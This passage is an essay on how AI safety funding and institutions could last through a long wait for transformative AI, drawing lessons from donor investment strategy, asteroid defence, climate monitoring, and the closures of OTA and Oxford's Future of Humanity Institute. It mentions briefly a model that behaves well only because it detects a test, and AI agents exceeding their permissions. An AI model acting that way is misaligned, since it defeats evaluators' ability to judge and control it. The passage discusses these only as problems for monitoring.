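Donors could also sell their AI shares now, but they might give up large gains. In 2024, FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its stake in Anthropic, about 8 per cent of the company, for roughly $1.3 billion. Even after Anthropic's later share issues, that stake would probably be worth tens of billions today. But owning AI shares gives a donor a financial reason to oppose restrictions on AI. Coefficient now makes some investments in AI companies, but by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it doesn't profit from the policies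 it supports.

A donor can protect current work by selling only part of its investments. Someone giving $400 million a year could move $1.2 billion into government bonds, enough for three years of grants, and leave the rest invested. This would insure the field more cheaply than asking every small charity to build its own reserve.

### Mission hedging

Some donors deliberately keep AI shares as a form of mission hedging, which means holding assets that will be worth most when the problem a donor cares about is worst. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran analysed the strategy in 2017, using the example of a foundation that fights climate change and owns oil shares. If oil companies do well, emissions will probably be higher, and the foundation will have more money to deal with them. Similarly, AI shares should rise if transformative AI is about to arrive.

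Suppose AI shares are equally likely to quadruple in a boom or lose three quarters of their value in a bust, while cash keeps its value. As before, suppose each doubling of spending adds the same benefit. The best fraction of a $100 million fund to hold in AI shares then depends on whether safety work has more leverage in a boom or a bust.

| Where work has more leverage | Share in AI companies | Fund after a boom | Fund after a bust |
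|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as much after a boom | 92% | $375m | $31m |
| Equal | 50% | $250m | $63m |
| Three times as much after a bust | 8% | $125m | $94m |

Mission hedging assumes that share prices rise and fall with the danger. In a bust like the dot-com crash, prices would collapse while the technology kept improving, so donors would lose money without the problem shrinking. If the crash did delay transformative AI for a long time, safety groups would need donors who had bet on its early arrival to keep funding salaries for years.

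Even when the bet succeeds, the gains may be hard to use. MacAskill and Taylor argue that very large sums would be difficult to spend well if AI arrived soon. A donor who hedges this way therefore needs to sell some shares during the boom, while there is still time to spend the money.

### Saving the money for later

The economist Philip Trammell argues for patient philanthropy, which means investing money now to give more later. He says most donors and governments are impatient and spend too much on the present. A patient donor can leave today's problems to them, let her money grow, and then pay for whatever they have neglected. At 5 per cent a year after inflation, $10 million becomes $26.5 million in 20 years and $115 million in 50.

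But the money may come too late. If transformative AI has a one in five chance of arriving in each five-year period, there is a 41 per cent chance that the money will still be in time after 20 years. The $26.5 million therefore has an expected value of about $10.9 million, barely more than the $10 million that could be spent today. A 1 per cent annual chance that the fund's managers lose the money or abandon its purpose would reduce the expected value to $8.9 million.

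Saving would have been a poor choice for AI safety donors so far. A million dollars invested in 2017 at 5 per cent would have grown to about $1.5 million by 2025, but the field's budget grew roughly sixtyfold over the same period. If returns diminish as in the mission-hedging example, that $1.5 million would have done about a fortieth as much good in 2025 as the original million in 2017.

A bust would reverse this, because each saved dollar is worth more when other funding disappears. If a donor waits five years and the field's budget will either double or halve in that time, saving is better than spending now when the chance of halving is above about a third. This assumes the same interest rate and chance of transformative AI as before, and leaves out the risk of mismanagement. The donor could avoid waiting too long by setting conditions in advance, such as releasing the money as soon as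 total grants fall by 30 per cent in a year, and in 2032 at the latest.

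## How asteroid defence kept going for decades

Saved money only helps during a long wait if people keep doing the work while nothing happens. Astronomers have kept searching for dangerous asteroids for more than forty years, even though no asteroid is known to have killed anyone in that time. NASA spent only about $4 million a year on the search in the first decade of its official programme.

### From a layer of clay to a search programme

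In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues reported unusually high levels of iridium in a thin layer of clay from the time the dinosaurs died out. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust and much more common in asteroids. They proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had hit the Earth and caused the extinction. Geologists argued about this for a decade before some identified a crater of the right age under the coast of Mexico's Yucatán peninsula.

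Few astronomers were looking for the next such asteroid. The first major search for near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets that come close to the Earth's orbit, had begun only in 1973, according to The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*. In 1989 an asteroid roughly 300 metres wide passed Earth within twice the Moon's distance, and astronomers discovered it only afterwards. Congress then asked NASA how to find such objects faster.

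NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992) proposed a network of telescopes that would find nearly all large near-Earth asteroids in about 25 years instead of several centuries. According to the report, people would generally have at least several decades to act if one was heading for the Earth. In *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, Landis, Johnson and Fast put the cost of six telescopes at about $50 million, plus $10 million to $15 million a year to run them.

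NASA never built the network. Morrison (2002) recalled in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* that when he presented the plan to a House committee in 1993, hardly anyone outside that committee supported it. In July 1994, fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks that amateurs could see through small telescopes. Landis and colleagues think the collision did much to bring about NASA's search programme. In 1998 Congress directed NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre wide within ten years.

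### The goal NASA met and the one it missed

NASA reached the 1998 goal at the end of 2010, about two years late. It could not afford new telescopes, so it mostly refitted old or little-used ones.

Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids they have missed by checking how often they find the same ones again. If nine out of ten large asteroids that cross a telescope's view are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is probably about 90 per cent complete, although the full calculation must allow for asteroids that are harder to see. The search also reduces the unknown risk, even if no asteroid is deflected. Once astronomers have shown that the catalogued asteroids will miss the Earth for the next century, most of the remaining danger comes from the tenth they have not found.

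In 2005 Congress set the harder goal of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020. An asteroid of that size could devastate a region. By January 2019 astronomers had found about 40 per cent. In May 2026 Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* put the share at still under half of an estimated 25,000.

Congress provided no money for the new goal, and the search continued on less than $4 million a year for another five years (Dreier, 2019, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*). Smaller asteroids are much harder to see. One 140 metres wide reflects about one-fiftieth as much light as one a kilometre wide with the same surface at the same distance. Many are dark, and ground-based telescopes have trouble searching close to the Sun. An infrared telescope in space could detect their heat, but NASA's planetary defence staff struggled to get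 money for one, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*.

The 2005 act still mattered. NASA is now building that telescope, NEO Surveyor, and in July 2026 Congress's audit office, the GAO, listed the act as the project's legal basis.

### Where the money came from

The figures below come from Dreier up to 2019 and from NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) after that.

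| Fiscal year | Budget | Main use or reason for the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7m | Observing time on ground telescopes |
| 2012 | $20.4m | Wider search, partly for asteroids that astronauts could visit |
| 2014 | $40.5m | Wider search, partly for an asteroid to move into orbit round the Moon |
| 2019 | $157m | $98m for DART, a test of deflection |
| 2024 | $296.7m | $255.7m for NEO Surveyor |
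| 2026 (requested) | $304.2m | $266.3m for NEO Surveyor |

Dreier, who works for the Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, attributes the first large budget increases to human spaceflight. In 2010 the Obama administration dropped a plan to return to the Moon and decided to send astronauts to an asteroid. NASA needed to find a suitable one, so the White House asked for five times as much money for the search. It asked to double that amount when NASA planned to move a small asteroid into orbit round the Moon. NASA carried out neither plan, but the search kept its larger budget.

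Congress began paying for DART before NASA had formally proposed it. Dreier suspects it did so because the Maryland laboratory managing the project was about to run out of planetary missions to build. The Planetary Society's *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years* concludes that outside events lead to new policies, while funding depends on events inside government. That is a plausible reading of one agency's history, but the National Research Council had also made a scientific case for more money in 2010, and nobody can tell how much funding that case would have won alone.

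Most of the budget growth since 2014 has gone to spacecraft. Excluding the NEO Surveyor space telescope, asteroid defence received $41 million in 2024, about the same as ten years earlier and considerably less after inflation. NASA expected the total budget to fall to about $80 million a year from 2028, once it had finished building the telescope.

### How astronomers handled false alarms

In March 1998 the Minor Planet Center, which collects asteroid observations from around the world, announced that an asteroid called 1997 XF11 would pass very close to the Earth in 2028 and might conceivably hit it. The centre wanted other specialists to make more observations, but many news organisations wrongly suggested that the Earth was doomed, according to EarthSky. Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory analysed the existing observations more thoroughly and found there had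 never been any danger. Within a day, other astronomers had found the asteroid in photographs from 1990, which confirmed that it would miss by a wide margin.

Astronomers then agreed to check one another's calculations before announcing a possible impact. The International Astronomical Union offered to have specialists review any such claim within 72 hours. Computer systems in California and Italy later began calculating the risks independently and publishing lists of every asteroid with a known chance of impact. This made it harder to exaggerate or hide a threat.

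In 1999 astronomers adopted the Torino scale, devised by Richard Binzel of MIT. It grades an asteroid from 0 to 10 by combining the chance of an impact with the energy it would release. Grades 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain. Since a revision in 2005, the descriptions of grades 1 to 4 have included a forecast that new observations will probably reduce the grade to 0.

Apophis, an asteroid more than 300 metres wide, received the highest grade so far, a 4, in December 2004. Its chance of hitting the Earth in 2029 reached 2.7 per cent before astronomers found it in older images and ruled out that collision. South Plains Astronomy's *Near-Earth Objects, History and Detection* (2021) notes that a later impact remained possible. In 2021, radar measurements finally ruled one out for at least a century.

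In early 2025 an asteroid 40 to 90 metres wide, 2024 YR4, reached grade 3. TGRT Haber's *NASA'dan Dünya için hayati karar* reports that the chance of an impact in December 2032 rose to 3.1 per cent on 18 February and fell to 0.36 per cent by 21 February. The European Space Agency had explained weeks earlier that the figure might well rise before it fell to zero. That May, members of both parties supported planetary defence at a House hearing described in SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch*. The alarm clearly hadn't discredited astronomers in the eyes of Congress, though a hearing is little evidence of what the public thought.

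### Why the odds often rise before they fall to zero

When astronomers discover an asteroid, they have seen only a short part of its orbit, so they can't say exactly where it will be several years later. Imagine its possible positions on the day it crosses the Earth's path as a line 1.28 million kilometres long. The Earth is about 12,800 kilometres wide and lies somewhere on that line. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a hit is

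12,800 ÷ 1,280,000 = 1 per cent

Suppose new observations halve the length of the line. If the Earth is still on it, the chance of impact doubles to 2 per cent, and another halving raises it to 4 per cent. But usually the line eventually becomes short enough to miss the Earth, and the chance drops to zero.

If 100 asteroids each start with a 1 per cent chance of hitting, then after the first halving about 50 drop to zero and 50 rise to 2 per cent. After the second, about 25 have a 4 per cent chance. The expected number of hits stays at one, so a rise from 1 to 3 per cent is no sign that the figure will keep rising. About a third of such asteroids would reach 3 per cent, and 97 per cent of those would still miss. With real asteroids, some positions are more likely than others, so the chance usually falls over a few days instead of all at once.

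### From finding asteroids to moving one

In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, injuring about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. No telescope had detected it because it approached from the direction of the Sun. Dreier doubts that the explosion caused the budget increase for 2014, since the White House had already settled its request. But *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg) connects the explosion with NASA's decision to take responsibility for planetary defence in 2016. NASA opened a Planetary Defense Coordination Office that January to issue warnings and lead the government's planning for an impact. NASA's inspector general had also criticised the organisation of the asteroid search in 2014, so Chelyabinsk was probably not the only reason for the decision.

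On 26 September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed the DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. Astronomers timed that orbit before and after the crash and found that it had shortened from 11 hours 55 minutes to about 11 hours 23 minutes. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds. Debris flying off the surface had added to the push.

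Deflection works only with early warning. Changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre a second moves it about 3,000 kilometres in ten years but only about 300 kilometres in one. Orbital effects can roughly triple these distances. Since the Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, ten years might be enough time for this change to make the asteroid miss, but one year would not be.

NEO Surveyor should provide more of that warning. According to SpaceNews, the mission aims to find two thirds of asteroids at least 140 metres wide in five years. TGRT Haber says it should find 90 per cent in 10 to 12 years. If it launches in September 2027, the earliest date NASA now gives, it would meet the 2005 goal between 2037 and 2039, almost two decades late.

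GAO found that the project was within its budget of about $1.6 billion and on course to launch by its committed date of June 2028. But it had little money in reserve, and problems with its detectors and a new test chamber had used up some of the spare time in its schedule. In October, NASA (2026) published a picture of a technician inspecting the telescope's six-metre sunshade.

Congress gave the NEO Surveyor telescope $300 million for 2026, more than the White House had requested (The Planetary Society, *You just saved NASA's budget*). For 2027 the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 46 per cent, but its request still funded NEO Surveyor and two other missions close to launch (Dreier 2026, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*). A House committee wanted to give the telescope at least $283.7 million (SpacePolicyOnline, *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*).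 In mid-November Congress had still not agreed a full budget, and NASA was operating on temporary funding that would expire on 11 December (The Planetary Society, *Save NASA Science Action Hub*).

### What AI safety could copy

A programme that costs $4 million a year gives politicians little reason to cancel it, but a low cost isn't enough to protect it. In 1993 Congress ended NASA's search for radio signals from other civilisations after a single year, although it cost only about $12 million. People joked about both searches, but asteroid hunters could point to craters as evidence of the danger, and soon afterwards to the marks on Jupiter.

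AI safety already gets more funding than asteroid defence. A tenth of what its main independent funders gave in 2025 is more than NASA spent on asteroid defence in 2024, excluding NEO Surveyor, so a small core of AI safety research could survive a very deep cut. The rules that many AI safety advocates want would cost companies far more than that core of research, which would make them harder to defend during a long wait for transformative AI.

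AI safety also has visible events. The break-in at Hugging Face, like the Chelyabinsk explosion, was alarming but did limited damage. Such events help to pass laws, and the 2005 act suggests that a law can be worth passing even without funding. But the AI safety laws in California and New York mostly put duties on companies. A law closer to the 2005 act would give a public body a lasting task, such as testing the most capable models every year and telling Congress how many it had failed to test. An unfunded duty may, however, lead politicians to think they have dealt with the problem.

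The asteroid search also benefited from work with other purposes. Spacewatch, a University of Arizona project that helped pioneer electronic searching, began in 1980 as a general study of comets and asteroids. The searches also gave scientists thousands of leftovers from the formation of the solar system to study. AI safety has similar by-products in security and quality control. But NEO Surveyor repeatedly lost NASA's competitions for science missions because its main purpose was defence, and it moved forward only after planetary defence got its own budget line. Research on preventing an AI takeover may also need its own budget, so that it doesn't have to compete with projects that have more immediate benefits.

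A countable target is the hardest part of asteroid defence for AI safety to copy. Regulators could count the share of leading models that outside experts test before release, or the share of power companies that repair known security flaws. These figures would give officials something to report in quiet years, but they would measure effort better than danger. Testing 90 per cent of models would not remove 90 per cent of the risk if the most dangerous model was among the untested 10 per cent, or if it was tested but behaved well only because it detected the test.

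Observing an asteroid doesn't change its course. An orbit measured well in 2010 is still useful today, whereas a safety test from 2010 would be useless for current AI, and even last year's may be too easy. The danger from asteroids also stays roughly constant, while AI can become more dangerous as a monitoring programme waits for funding. Companies don't profit from creating asteroid risks, so NASA could meet its 1998 goal without restricting anybody's business. Asteroid defence is therefore a better model for public monitoring of AI than for limiting what AI companies may build.

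## How climate science kept going for decades

Climate scientists have had a harder job than asteroid hunters because acting on their warnings costs powerful industries money. Even so, they have measured carbon dioxide in the air almost continuously since 1958 and have summarised the evidence for governments every five to eight years since 1990. Their forecasts of global temperature have mostly been good, but emissions have kept rising.

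### One measurement, repeated since 1958

In 1958 Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. Within a few years he had shown that the level falls each northern summer as plants grow, recovers in winter, and is slightly higher every year. The annual average rose from 316 parts per million in 1959 to 377 in 2004, according to NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. *Atmospheric carbon dioxide hits record 431 ppm* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports an average of about 431 for April 2026, then the highest for any month on record.

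Roger Revelle, who brought Keeling to Scripps, had preferred large surveys every ten years or so. A few scattered measurements would have left people wondering whether the rise was real or a random fluctuation, as Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Keeling Curve Lessons* points out, but nobody seriously doubts the rise shown by an unbroken curve.

Keeping the curve accurate took tedious work. In the early 1970s Keeling discovered that his instruments gave different readings for carbon dioxide in nitrogen and in air. He had calibrated them with nitrogen mixtures, so he had to raise every past figure by 2.5 to 4 parts per million, about three years' growth at the time. *The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record* (Sundquist and Keeling, 2009) explains that he kept using the old mixtures alongside new ones so that early and late readings stayed comparable. He once told an official that such problems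 might never be solved "simply because they bore people". His son Ralph, the paper's co-author, took over the programme in 2005.

Keeling's carbon dioxide measurements bored funders. In 1964 congressional budget cuts stopped them for several months, and they might never have resumed if Keeling had not fought for them. Two years later a government manager suggested to Keeling that federal scientists take over the routine work and free "creative scientists such as yourself" for other things, although the manager's agency had not yet shown it could do it. Officials tried again in the 1970s and 1980s to move the measurements to NOAA. One funder demanded two new discoveries a year. Keeling paid for the work mostly with grants lasting two or three years.

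Funding ran short again after Keeling's death. The programme's budget fell from about $700,000 a year to $350,000 when the National Science Foundation stopped contributing, according to Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements*. Physics Today's *Atmospheric monitoring program suffers funding loss* (2013) reported that Scripps asked for donations on Twitter in 2013.

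Even some opponents of climate policy want such records to continue. The physicist William Happer, who thinks more carbon dioxide is good for the planet, told the journalist Andrew Revkin that he would maintain every measurement system if he could. Revkin's *Sustaining Long-Term Science in a Short-Term World* quotes him explaining that this is hard because Congress asks scientists who have been doing the same thing for 50 years whether they're finished yet.

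### The Charney report

In July 1979, nine scientists led by Jule Charney of MIT met for five days in Woods Hole, Massachusetts. The White House science office had asked how far it could trust predictions of global warming. Charney's group asked how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and did not try to forecast how much coal and oil people would burn.

The National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979) estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. The panel had looked for an overlooked effect that would make the warming negligible and found none. It also thought the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by several decades, so a substantial change might already be unavoidable by the time people noticed it.

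The estimated range of warming from a doubling of atmospheric CO2, 1.5 to 4.5°C, remained largely unchanged for 40 years (Sousounis 2020). In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate that was still 3°C. Governments that waited for a more precise figure before acting would have waited four decades.

### How the climate panel works

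Two United Nations agencies set up the IPCC in 1988. *Leaving the IPCC and UNFCCC is Bad for the United States* (Pielke, 2026) says the United States supported it partly to counter exaggerated claims by climate activists. The panel does no research of its own. Governments and scientific organisations nominate authors for its reports, a bureau of elected scientists chooses among the nominees, and those chosen work unpaid.

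Outside experts comment on the first draft, and governments join them for the second. The authors have to answer every comment. For the 2021 volume on physical science, 234 authors answered more than 78,000 comments. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line until they all agree, while the authors make sure it still matches the full chapters. An oil-exporting country can use this step to weaken a sentence, but a government that has approved every line has a harder time dismissing the report later.

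The panel attaches probabilities to ordinary words. "Likely", for example, means a chance of at least 66 per cent. Its conclusions about human influence became firmer as evidence accumulated:

| Report | What the panel concluded |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Observations would probably not clearly confirm a stronger greenhouse effect for a decade or more |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on climate |
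| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely (over 66%) caused most of the warming of the past 50 years |
| 2007 | Very likely (over 90%) |
| 2013 | Human influence extremely likely (over 95%) to be the main cause of warming since the mid-20th century |
| 2021 | Humans have unequivocally warmed the climate |

Nobody can fairly accuse the panel of raising a false alarm in 1990. But its terms for probability work less well with ordinary readers. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people took "very likely" to mean much less than 90 per cent, even when they could look up the panel's definition. Printing the numerical probabilities beside the words helped.

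A chapter in the panel's 2007 report wrongly said Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date taken from a source that had not been peer-reviewed. The panel admitted the error in 2010 and, after an outside review, adopted a formal procedure for corrections.

### How well the forecasts did

In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and three co-authors compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures measured after each was published. Ten were consistent with those measurements.

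A climate model can be right about physics and still give the wrong temperature because its users guessed wrong about future emissions. Hausfather and his co-authors therefore also calculated how much warming each projection implied for a given amount of extra trapped heat:

implied warming from doubled CO₂ = *F* × (change in temperature ÷ change in trapped heat)

Here *F* is the extra heat that a doubling of carbon dioxide traps, about 3.7 watts per square metre. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations. James Hansen's middle scenario from 1988 predicted too much warming, mostly because it assumed people would emit more methane and ozone-depleting gases than they did.

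The Conversation's *40 years ago scientists predicted climate change and hey they were right* tests the Charney report more simply. Carbon dioxide rose by about 21 per cent in 40 years and the Earth warmed by 0.66°C, which would correspond to about 2.5°C of warming if carbon dioxide doubled. That is close to the report's estimate of 3°C, but partly by luck, since the calculation ignores other greenhouse gases, the cooling effect of air pollution and the way oceans delay warming.

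Global average temperature is one of the easier things to predict. Charney's group said in 1979 that it could not forecast regional changes with confidence, and regional forecasts are still much less certain than forecasts of the global average.

### The predictions that opponents quote

In 2008, Thomas Peterson, William Connolley and John Fleck reviewed scientific papers from 1965 to 1979 and found 44 that pointed to warming, 7 that pointed to cooling and 20 that took neither side. They were testing a claim that opponents of climate policy often make, that scientists predicted an ice age in the 1970s. Far more people saw "The Cooling World", a 1975 *Newsweek* article, than read the journals.

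Campaigners supplied other examples. Al Gore said in 2009 that there was a 75 per cent chance that the Arctic would lose all its ice for part of the summer within five to seven years. The scientist he cited said he had never given such a figure. The Blaze's *'GOOD RIDDANCE': Trump dunks on climate alarmists over ridiculous doomsday scenario* (2026) was still citing the remark 17 years later. In 2018 the IPCC said emissions would have to fall by about 45 per cent by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C. A few months later the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez turned this policy deadline into a date for doomsday when she said that young people felt the world would end in 12 years.

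Scientists gave opponents some help with RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions that many papers treated as what would happen without new climate policy. Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued in 2017 that it assumed implausible amounts of coal, and Hausfather and Glen Peters made a similar complaint in 2020. In April 2026 researchers proposed new scenarios without it. They called such high emissions "implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emission trends, according to Fox News' *Trump celebrates after UN climate committee moves away*.

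President Trump said this proved the projections wrong. Detlef van Vuuren, who helped lead work on both sets of scenarios, replies in *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* (2026) that RCP8.5 was always an unlikely case with severe effects. On 23 November Trump went further and claimed that the IPCC had withdrawn its climate science, as Raw Story reported in *'GONE! GONE! GONE!' Trump posts baffling climate rant saying science was 'withdrawn'* (2026). The IPCC had not withdrawn it, according to Yandell (2026) in *Trump Incorrectly Claims ‘Extreme’ Climate Science Was ‘Debunked’*.

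Scientists' accurate forecasts therefore did not protect climate science from inaccurate forecasts by its supporters. AI safety is more exposed, because it has no body like the IPCC whose published forecasts outsiders could compare with campaigners' claims.

### Treaty meetings and organised opposition

In 1992 governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, and the US Senate approved it unanimously. The convention's members have held a conference every year since 1995, except in 2020 because of the pandemic. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country sets its own target and is supposed to strengthen it over time.

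The meetings give governments a regular deadline and a place to criticise one another, but they don't force anyone to cut emissions. Pielke describes the convention as little more than a talking shop for American policy, since Congress has never passed a law turning it into binding cuts. Yandell calls the most recent talks a failure.

From 1989 until 2002, the Global Climate Coalition, a group of oil, coal, car and other businesses, campaigned against binding emissions limits. In 1995 its own scientific advisers wrote in a draft paper that the basic science of the greenhouse effect could not be denied, but the coalition kept stressing the doubts in public. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues reported in 2023 that most of the warming projections Exxon's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 had been accurate, although the company publicly questioned climate models.

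It is hard to say how many years of delay this caused. Notes prepared for a State Department official in 2001 credited the coalition with helping to persuade President George W. Bush to reject Kyoto. But the Senate had already voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy, and voters disliked expensive fuel regardless of Exxon's efforts.

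Each year of delay means emissions have to fall faster later. Suppose the world can emit carbon dioxide at the current rate for 40 more years before it passes some temperature limit. Cutting emissions by about 2.5 per cent every year would keep the world within that limit, because total future emissions are roughly this year's emissions divided by the yearly rate of cuts. If emissions stay level for 20 years first, the cuts have to be 5 per cent a year. After 30 level years, they have to be 10 per cent. The climate scientist Johan Rockström says the world now needs cuts of 5 per cent a year, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026).

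### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

Trump's second administration has tested these institutions more severely than any earlier budget dispute. For 2026 it asked Congress to close NOAA's research office, which monitors greenhouse gases around the world, and to cut NASA's science spending by nearly half. Congress refused, and its spending bill provided $634 million for the office and cut NASA's science budget by only about 1 per cent (Freedman 2026, *Trump wants to slash funding for federal climate and weather research*).

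The money did not undo the damage. Tangermann's *Former NASA Employee Issues Desperate Plea to Head of Agency* reports that about a fifth of NASA's staff had already left and that the agency had told employees to plan the end of a working satellite that measures carbon dioxide. In June 2026 the National Science Foundation was due to start removing a $368 million network of 900 ocean instruments, which it expected to take about 15 months (Green Matters' *The Trump Administration Is Dismantling a $368 Million Ocean Monitoring System* (2026)). A later government could restore a budget in a year but could not recover the missed readings.

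Mauna Loa was still operating in the spring of 2026, although the White House wanted to cut its funding again in 2027. Keeling had argued for keeping two separate records there in case NOAA's ran into trouble. Scripps and NOAA use separate instruments, but NOAA runs the observatory, gives Scripps a grant and lends it staff. Since 1995 NOAA has also prepared the calibration gases that other laboratories use. Morgan and Keeling (2025) warn in *How the dismantling of NOAA threatens the Keeling Curve* that losing NOAA could therefore end both records. They estimate that fewer than 30 people in the world specialise in this work.

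Stations elsewhere, such as Kennaook/Cape Grim in Australia, would become more important if Mauna Loa closed, according to UNSW's *Mauna Loa Observatory captured the reality of climate change* (2025). Ralph Keeling has helped set up a foundation to raise money from donors, companies and governments.

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave both the climate convention and the IPCC. Mail & Guardian's *Climate leaders condemn US withdrawal from UN frameworks* (2026) reports that leaving the convention takes a year, and Eos' *Trump Pulls United States Out of International Climate Efforts* reports that lawyers doubt whether a president can leave a treaty the Senate approved. No other country has followed. An organisation with nearly 200 member governments can evidently survive losing the most powerful one, at least for a while, but a measurement programme that depends on one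 government may not survive losing that government's support.

### What AI safety could borrow

AI safety has no equivalent of Keeling's curve. METR's time horizon comes closest, but its tasks are now too easy for the best models. Researchers could partly solve this problem by overlapping their tests, as Keeling did with his standards. They would run each new test alongside the old one on the same models for a year or two, which would require companies to keep older models available. Researchers could also track how many times AI agents exceed their permissions per thousand hours of work. Unlike a test score, this figure would measure unsafe behaviour directly. However, companies would have to share their records, and better monitoring might raise the figure even if agents behaved no worse.

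Such a series would probably be safest at a university with several funders, including some outside the United States. It should also have its own computers and test data. Even with two organisations measuring the same air, Scripps found that one agency's budget could endanger both sets of measurements.

AI researchers could most easily copy climate science's calibrated language and the way Charney's group separated a scientific question from a forecast of human behaviour. For example, they could ask how much damage a misaligned system with certain abilities could do, without first agreeing on when anyone will build it, and their answer would still be useful if the date moved by twenty years.

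The IPCC's procedure is harder to adapt. Line-by-line approval by governments would make an AI report slower to produce but harder for them to disown. The existing International AI Safety Report doesn't use it. A cycle of five to eight years could work during a long stall, but if AI kept progressing at its 2026 pace, the report would be out of date before delegates agreed on the summary.

Climate scientists also had advantages that procedures can't provide. They have known since the 19th century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and its level in the atmosphere has risen every year since Keeling began measuring it. The IPCC could therefore become more certain with each report. No comparable law connects an AI system's computing power or test scores with the chance that it will try to take control. If AI progress stalled, evidence about that danger might stop accumulating, and a panel could report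 the same uncertainty for twenty years.

Even with those advantages, good science did not produce enough action. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990, although Raw Story cites a projection that they will fall in 2026. The worst scenarios became less plausible partly because the price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent in the 2010s, after Germany, China and other countries subsidised them for years. A similar change in AI would need safety methods cheap enough for companies to adopt without being legally required to, and somebody would have to pay for developing them long before they were profitable.

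## Which institutions and rules would last through a long wait

Most public bodies that monitor AI are only a few years old and have little legal protection. Two older institutions that studied the dangers of new technology closed for different reasons, despite their good reputations.

### Two institutions that closed

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise its members on the likely good and bad effects of new technology. Members mainly wanted technical advice that did not come from the president's officials, according to Kunkle's *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (1995). The office produced about 750 assessments and other documents. By 1995 it had 190 employees and a budget of $21.97 million, and its governing board had equal numbers from each party (AIP's *On the Edge* (1995)).

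Republicans took control of Congress that January after promising to shrink the government. Critics said that OTA's reports took too long for lawmakers who had to decide quickly, that some were biased, and that other agencies already did the same work (Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*). Kunkle notes that members had worried about duplication since before the office opened. Leary (1995), in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, called OTA widely praised but little known to the public. Robert Filner, then a Democratic congressman, later said that the Republican Speaker, Newt Gingrich, "had to cut something" and that OTA lacked political support (CSRL's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*).

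Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 but never repealed the 1972 act that created it, so it could reopen the office by funding it and reappointing its two boards. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out. Congress had also asked its audit office, the GAO, to take on some of the work. The GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then opened a science office that planned to grow from 49 analysts to 140. The work was probably safer there because members of Congress needed the GAO for many other things, but rebuilding the capacity took more than twenty years.

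Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2005, did much of the early academic work on risks from advanced AI. According to its closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its final report, Anders Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation" by the faculty (Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*), but also admits that the institute neglected university politics, as Cherwell reports. Both documents give the institute's side, and the faculty might explain the closure differently.

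The Future of Humanity Institute's host faculty at Oxford had barred it from raising money, so more donations would not have saved it. An endowment might not have helped either if the faculty still controlled hiring. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside the institute, had already become independent and survived (The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*). Independence frees a group from a hostile faculty but can leave it dependent on a few donors.

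### What gives an institution staying power

| Protection | What it makes harder | How the institution can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A president or minister closing it alone | Lawmakers stop funding it |
| Separate budget line | Managers spending its money on something else | Opponents can easily find the line and cut it |
| International mandate | One government ending the work | The country that hosts it stops paying |
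| Permanent university post | Dismissing someone who studies an unfashionable subject | Nobody replaces her when she retires |
| Everyday use | Dismissing the work because AGI has not arrived | Routine tasks crowd out preparation for rare dangers |

These protections can conflict. A separate budget line helped NASA's asteroid telescope but made the Office of Technology Assessment easy to cut. A new programme probably needs its own budget line while it is growing, but may be safer inside a larger agency once politicians lose interest.

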